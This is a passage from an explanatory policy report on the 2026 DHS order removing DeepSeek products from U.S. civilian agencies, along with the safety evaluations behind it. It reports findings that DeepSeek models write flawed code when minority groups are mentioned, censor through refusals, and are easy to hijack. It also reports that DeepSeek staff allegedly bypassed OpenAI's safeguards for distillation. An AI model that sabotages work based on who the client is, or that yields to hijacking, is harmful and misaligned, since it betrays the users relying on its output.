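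CAISI, also using politically sensitive questions, found misleading Party narratives in only 5 percent of V3.1's English answers. The two results can both be right, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square suppresses an answer without stating anything false. That refusal would raise Promptfoo's figure but not CAISI's. In a separate test from December 2025, CAISI found that R1-0528 matched about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese. The model and scoring were different, so this result doesn't mean that the problem had doubled since September.

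Running DeepSeek's downloaded weights avoids only part of its censorship. The House committee described two layers, an automatic filter that removes answers before the user sees them and a bias built into the model. The filter belongs to the hosted service, so the downloaded weights don't include it, but they do retain the bias. NowSecure, which recommended self-hosting, likewise said the built-in censorship would remain "unless the model is customized".

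This bias would matter to a diplomat using DeepSeek to summarize a cable on Taiwan, particularly one written in Chinese, but an official summarizing a memo on parking permits would probably never notice it. Some evidence therefore supports Tennessee's and Alabama's objections to DeepSeek's output, though CAISI published it half a year after the states acted.

### Code for disfavored groups

On November 20, 2025, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported on programming tests it had given DeepSeek's models. The models normally coded well, but they tended to write flawed code when CrowdStrike added references to subjects that are politically sensitive in China, particularly repressed minorities, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank.

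If the effect is real, it is the best reason to distrust DeepSeek's weights even on a disconnected server. A contractor might ask for a login page for a Uyghur community organization and get one that leaks passwords, with no reason to suspect that the client's name had caused the flaw. The code could also run on other machines long after the model was removed.

FDD goes further and writes that China's leading models "act on" the Party line. That suggests intent, which worse code does not establish. DeepSeek may have trained its models to avoid or disparage certain groups, which as a side effect made their work worse whenever those groups come up. The contractor would get the same result either way, but the difference matters greatly to a government deciding whether DeepSeek is careless or hostile. Settling the question would take evidence about how DeepSeek trained the models.

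CrowdStrike sells security products and was reporting on its own experiment. Its claim deserves less confidence than the finding on hijacking until someone repeats the test with other models and with equally irrelevant references to groups that the Chinese government doesn't object to.

The tests support the argument that the weights themselves carry risks fairly well for DeepSeek's 2025 models, at least on hijacking and bias. None reported finding a deliberate backdoor, which would be more alarming. Retraining can also change the weights. Ticong notes that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. A rule that covers every derivative of R1 therefore includes some models that may no longer have R1's flaws.

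### Do the findings apply to V4?

Findings about older DeepSeek models may not apply to V4. The findings on cost, for example, changed within months. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best model at 35 percent lower cost. By the following spring, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, according to CAISI (2026).

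That evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. It measured ability and cost but did not cover hijacking, jailbreaks or political bias. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well V4 Pro carries out hacking tasks and found it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Such results help show how dangerous the model could be if hackers used it, but not whether it is safe for an agency to use.

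The closest thing to a government safety test of V4 is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026), a report on another Chinese company's model. CAISI downloaded V4's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers for comparison. The report gives V4's safety scores only in charts, but its written conclusions imply that V4 was probably easier to hijack than GLM-5.2. They also imply that V4 did worse on biology, answering sensitive questions more often than GLM-5.2, which answered them much more often than the American models did.

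The comparison somewhat favors the American models, because CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters switched on, as the public gets them, and tested V4 without any. The comparison is fair for an agency that downloads V4 and adds no filters, but a vendor that puts its own filters around V4 might get better results.

The Chinese model GLM-5.2 complicates the case for rules based on nationality. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, choosing the most effective for each task, and none worked. When CAISI developed new attacks automatically, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than closed American models but later than other open-weight models. A Chinese company can evidently train a model to resist hijacking, so DeepSeek's poor results in 2025 are evidence about DeepSeek's models more than about Chinese models as a group.

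No government has published a test of V4's political bias or of the code it writes for disfavored groups. As of early December 2026, NIST had listed no further CAISI evaluation of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek still works under the same Chinese rules on what AI may generate, so V4 may well share its predecessors' bias.

### The accusation of copying American models

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models through their outputs. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Distillation can be legitimate, but American developers generally forbid customers to use it to build rival models.

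Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government" awareness. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also identifies which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called these campaigns the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

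American companies had made similar accusations before. OpenAI told the House committee, for the committee's 2025 report, that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning and had used its models to grade and filter training data. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, but they also have the records of who used their services. The advisory adds the judgment of three agencies that have their own intelligence.

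The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied such accusations, saying Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to TechRadar. DeepSeek gave a narrower account in a disclosure reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. It said it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. The company acknowledged that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added any in the last phase of that training. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer OpenAI's main charge, which was about using reasoning outputs to teach a model such as R1 to reason. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base model further, and its account covers only the earlier training.

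The advisory appeared more than six weeks after the date of the DHS order, which does not cite it. Distillation also would not make DeepSeek more dangerous to use, because training a model on ChatGPT's outputs does not make an official's memo less safe on the server that runs the model. A government might still refuse to buy from a company that it believes steals from American ones. That would be a reason to stop paying for DeepSeek's programming interface, but a weaker reason to avoid the weights, which are free.

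## What did the 2026 order for civilian agencies add?

In an order dated July 24, 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had. Agencies had previously used their own discretion (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*), and the order gave them a common rule. It is also the first federal measure known to mention other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, but Mullin did not explain how agencies should identify such products or set a deadline for the removal.

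### How a FASCSA order comes about

Mullin acted under FASCSA, the supply chain law that followed the Kaspersky episode. The law created the Federal Acquisition Security Council to look for technology that could let someone spy on agencies, disrupt their work or tamper with their data. A senior official from the Office of Management and Budget chairs the council. The other members come from the General Services Administration, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, according to the council's final rule.

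A case can start inside or outside the government. For example, a security company that finds a flaw in a foreign product can refer it to the council. The council then reviews public and non-public information about the supplier and decides what to recommend, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

The council sends its recommendation to the three officials who can issue an order: the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Each can adopt, change or decline it without the others' agreement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Treasury could therefore have to remove a product that the Pentagon keeps.

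The council must notify the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. If an order follows, the supplier can appeal to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified of the order. According to Mayer Brown, the government publishes the orders but not the council's recommendations.

Orders can also affect contractors. A contractor that finds a prohibited product in its work has three business days to tell the agency. It then has ten more business days to report what it is doing about the problem, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

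The government published its first FASCSA order in September 2025, almost seven years after the law passed. The order, from the Director of National Intelligence, barred intelligence agencies from using products of Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces the entry from the government's contracting website. The entry appeared 66 days after the order, which has no end date. For more information, it refers readers to an announcement on JWICS, a network for top-secret material that most contractors can't access.

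### What the DHS order requires

DHS published the DeepSeek order (2026-01) as an appendix to document 2026-21447 in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Bot Mutiny quotes both at length.

The purchasing ban covers information technology from DeepSeek and its affiliates, which presumably include High Flyer, since Liang controls both. Agencies must also keep these products off their lists of approved products, their service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces.

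The removal duty covers the same products as the purchasing ban and adds "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) don't mention third-party products when describing the purchasing ban. On that reading, an agency could buy a writing assistant built on R1 but would have to remove it at once. Few purchasing officers would buy a product under those terms, so the removal duty probably works as a purchasing ban too.

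The order exempts national security systems and systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The exemption follows FASCSA, which gives the Secretary of Defense authority over national security systems across the government and the Director of National Intelligence authority over the most sensitive ones. Neither official is known to have published an order against DeepSeek, which leaves a small gap. Sections 1532 and 6604 of the December 2025 defense act cover the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so they don't apply to a classified network at the State Department outside its intelligence bureau. Other security rules probably keep DeepSeek off such a network.

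An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must request an exception in writing and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a critical function or the national interest. It must also describe any other steps it could take to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, approves or rejects the request. This is stricter than Section 1532, under which the Secretary of Defense grants waivers to the Defense Department.

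### Did agencies miss the deadline for exceptions?

Agencies could request exceptions "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". The order was issued on July 24, so the deadline was September 22, four weeks before DHS published the order in the Federal Register on October 20.

Agencies probably received the order before it was published, because it took effect on issuance and they couldn't carry out an instruction they hadn't seen. Mullin also sent a copy to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget. The Acronis order was also published months after its date, so the long delay doesn't show that agencies were unaware of the DeepSeek order. No public document shows when each agency received it. According to EconoTimes, the published documents don't reveal whether any agency requested an exception.

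Johnson reports that the notice contains a letter from Mullin dated June 26. If the 60 days began then, they ended on August 25. July 24 is the safer start date because it is the release date on the signed order, but DHS has not explained the difference. Johnson also wrote that agencies must ask for exceptions 60 days in advance. That would let an agency ask at any time, but it contradicts the order's wording.

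Vendors were worse off than agencies. Those whose customers had not told them about the order learned of it in October, apparently too late for the customers to request exceptions for their products.

### How the order compares with earlier federal measures

The table compares the order with four earlier measures in three cases.

| Measure | DeepSeek's app on an office phone | Open weights on an agency server | A vendor's product built on the weights |
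|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department emails, early 2025 | Prohibited | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Energy Department rules, by August 2025 | Prohibited | Prohibited, according to the University of Idaho | Not mentioned |
| Section 1532, for the Pentagon | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if the model is unaltered; unclear after heavy retraining |
| Section 6604, for intelligence agencies | Covered on national security systems | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
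| DHS order, for civilian agencies | Agency must remove it | Agency must probably remove them | Agency must remove it, but the scope is unclear |

The order changes least for officials with DeepSeek's app on their office phones, because several agencies had already banned or blocked it. Agencies without their own rule now have a clear duty to delete the app.

The order's published terms don't expressly prohibit officials from reinstalling the app or opening DeepSeek's website. The Commerce Department's emails of early 2025 prohibited both, so rules like these are still useful. An agency could also block the website. The order doesn't cover officials' private phones, whereas NASA's rule prohibits staff from putting the agency's data into DeepSeek on any phone.

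The order's treatment of open weights on agency servers is a bigger change. The order covers products that DeepSeek developed, which most naturally includes models it publishes for download. Mullin also seems to have had downloaded models in mind. He wrote of "DeepSeek-hosted instances" when discussing the collection of personal data, and warned separately that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Most earlier civilian measures either didn't cover downloaded models or were unclear about them.

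This reading creates a problem for government researchers, because the published terms include no general exception for research. CAISI ran V4 on its own cloud servers and published a report with the results 16 days before the date of the order. It would probably need CISA's approval to repeat the test, unless rented servers don't count as an agency system under the order. CAISI would have a good case, since the government needs to know what Chinese models can do. Any research that the Energy Department had exempted at its national laboratories may now need CISA's approval too. The stalled bill to bar DeepSeek from government devices was better on this point because it included an exception for security researchers.

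The most ambitious part of the order covers products from other companies. No earlier civilian rule is known to have required an agency to find out whether such a product runs on a DeepSeek model.

### What is a DeepSeek "implementation"?

The order does not define "implementations". Suppose an agency pays an American company for a writing assistant. The company could have used DeepSeek's technology in any of these ways:

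- The assistant sends each memo to DeepSeek through its programming interface.
- It runs an unaltered copy of R1 on the company's American servers.
- It runs a model that the company made by heavily retraining R1.
- It runs a different model that the company trained on R1's answers.
- It runs a model that the company trained from scratch with a method DeepSeek published.
- It has no DeepSeek model inside, but the company's programmers used one to write some of the code.

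The order almost certainly covers the assistant that sends memos to DeepSeek and the one that runs an unaltered R1. It probably also covers the retrained model, because the company developed its product "using" R1. This wording is better than Section 1532's "developed by", which leaves heavily retrained models in doubt.

But "developed using" also creates new uncertainty. Read literally, it could cover an accounting program if a programmer once asked DeepSeek to fix a few lines of the program's code. It is harder to decide whether the phrase covers a model trained on R1's answers, which contains none of R1's weights but may have picked up some of its behavior, including its political bias.

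The risks Mullin cited suggest a narrower meaning. His concern about prompts reaching China applies only to products that contact DeepSeek, and his concern about malware and other vulnerabilities applies to products that contain its models. Neither gives much reason to ban a product because its maker read one of DeepSeek's papers. DHS probably meant products that run a DeepSeek model or a version of one, but a vendor can't rely on that until DHS confirms it.

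Even with a good definition, agencies would still have to find these products. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China concluded in November 2026 that much of the American use of Chinese models is "hard to track". To learn how companies use them, the committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed internal evaluation records. Few agencies could investigate each of their software suppliers this way. The order's published terms don't require vendors to declare which models they use, although bidders must make such a declaration for Huawei equipment. The duty to report within three business days may help, but only once a contractor knows what its product contains.

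It is also unclear what contractors may do on their own computers. Suppose a consultant drafts a report for the Treasury using a copy of R1 on a private laptop. The DHS order requires removal from agency systems, and the laptop isn't one. However, according to DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*, federal purchasing rules separately prohibit violating any FASCSA order that applies to a contract. After the Acronis order, an article in the National Law Review said contractors could only guess what counted as prohibited "use". The consultant may now face the same uncertainty. Section 1532 is clear on this point for Pentagon contracts.

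### A removal duty with no end date

Agencies had to remove DeepSeek's products "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception". The published terms set no deadline for finishing the removal and don't require agencies to report that they have finished. DHS was more specific about Kaspersky in 2017, when it gave agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it.

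Removing a model from the software that processes an agency's benefit claims takes longer than deleting an app, which can be done in a day. Mullin evidently expected some delay, since he encouraged agencies, but did not require them, to watch their network traffic, keep fuller logs and flag unusual activity until "full removal".

The 60-day limit on requesting exceptions is a problem for agencies that discover a product late. If an agency found R1 inside its claims software in November 2026, it would have to remove the software immediately, and the deadline for requesting an exception would have passed. CISA might accept a late request, but the published terms don't guarantee that. Counting the 60 days from the discovery of each product would work better. This change could be made when the Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the order, which must happen within a year and annually after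 that, according to EconoTimes.

DHS published no estimate of the order's cost and no count of the products that agencies have to remove, so nobody outside the government can tell how much work the order involves. Removing the apps will probably be easy, but nobody has published a count of the DeepSeek models inside the software that agencies buy.

### The evidence DHS did not publish

DHS says it acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", but it has published neither. The sources cited in the order's footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app. These sources support the claims about data in China and the app's poor security, but give much less support for banning the models. NowSecure recommended self-hosting, which civilian agencies probably can't do now without an exception.

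Mullin said the models "may" contain malware, but no public test has reported any, and the published order does not report a confirmed breach. DeepSeek's models are easy to hijack, but that is a security vulnerability rather than malware.

The council may have stronger evidence. It can use classified information, and officials would have good reason to protect an intelligence source. But readers can't give the order extra weight on the basis of evidence that may not exist. DHS could have said whether any unpublished evidence concerned the hosted service, the models or both. If it concerned only the hosted service, the case for removing downloaded models would be weak.

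DeepSeek should have received notice of the council's recommendation and a chance to respond, but no reply from the company is public. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on October 20 that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect Chinese companies' rights, Bot Mutiny reports.

### Why civilian agencies came last

Mullin's order came seven months after Congress restricted DeepSeek at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. No official is known to have explained the delay.

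Congress used the annual defense act to restrict DeepSeek at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, while the device bill stayed in committee. For civilian agencies, DHS then used FASCSA, which requires a review by the council and time for the supplier to respond. The council's timetable isn't public, so we can't tell how long it spent on DeepSeek.

Civilian agencies were probably covered later because they had no annual bill like the defense act. The blocks that several of them had already adopted may also have made a common rule seem less urgent. Both explanations are inferences, and nothing public suggests that anyone decided to leave civilian agencies until last.

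FASCSA's procedure can't fully explain the delay, because DHS had a quicker option. In 2017 it had removed Kaspersky's software with a cybersecurity directive, which needed no recommendation from the council. A similar directive in early 2025 could have taken DeepSeek's app off civilian agencies' phones within weeks. That directive would not have barred agencies from buying DeepSeek's products, which may be why DHS used FASCSA instead. But DHS could have issued a directive first and a FASCSA order later.
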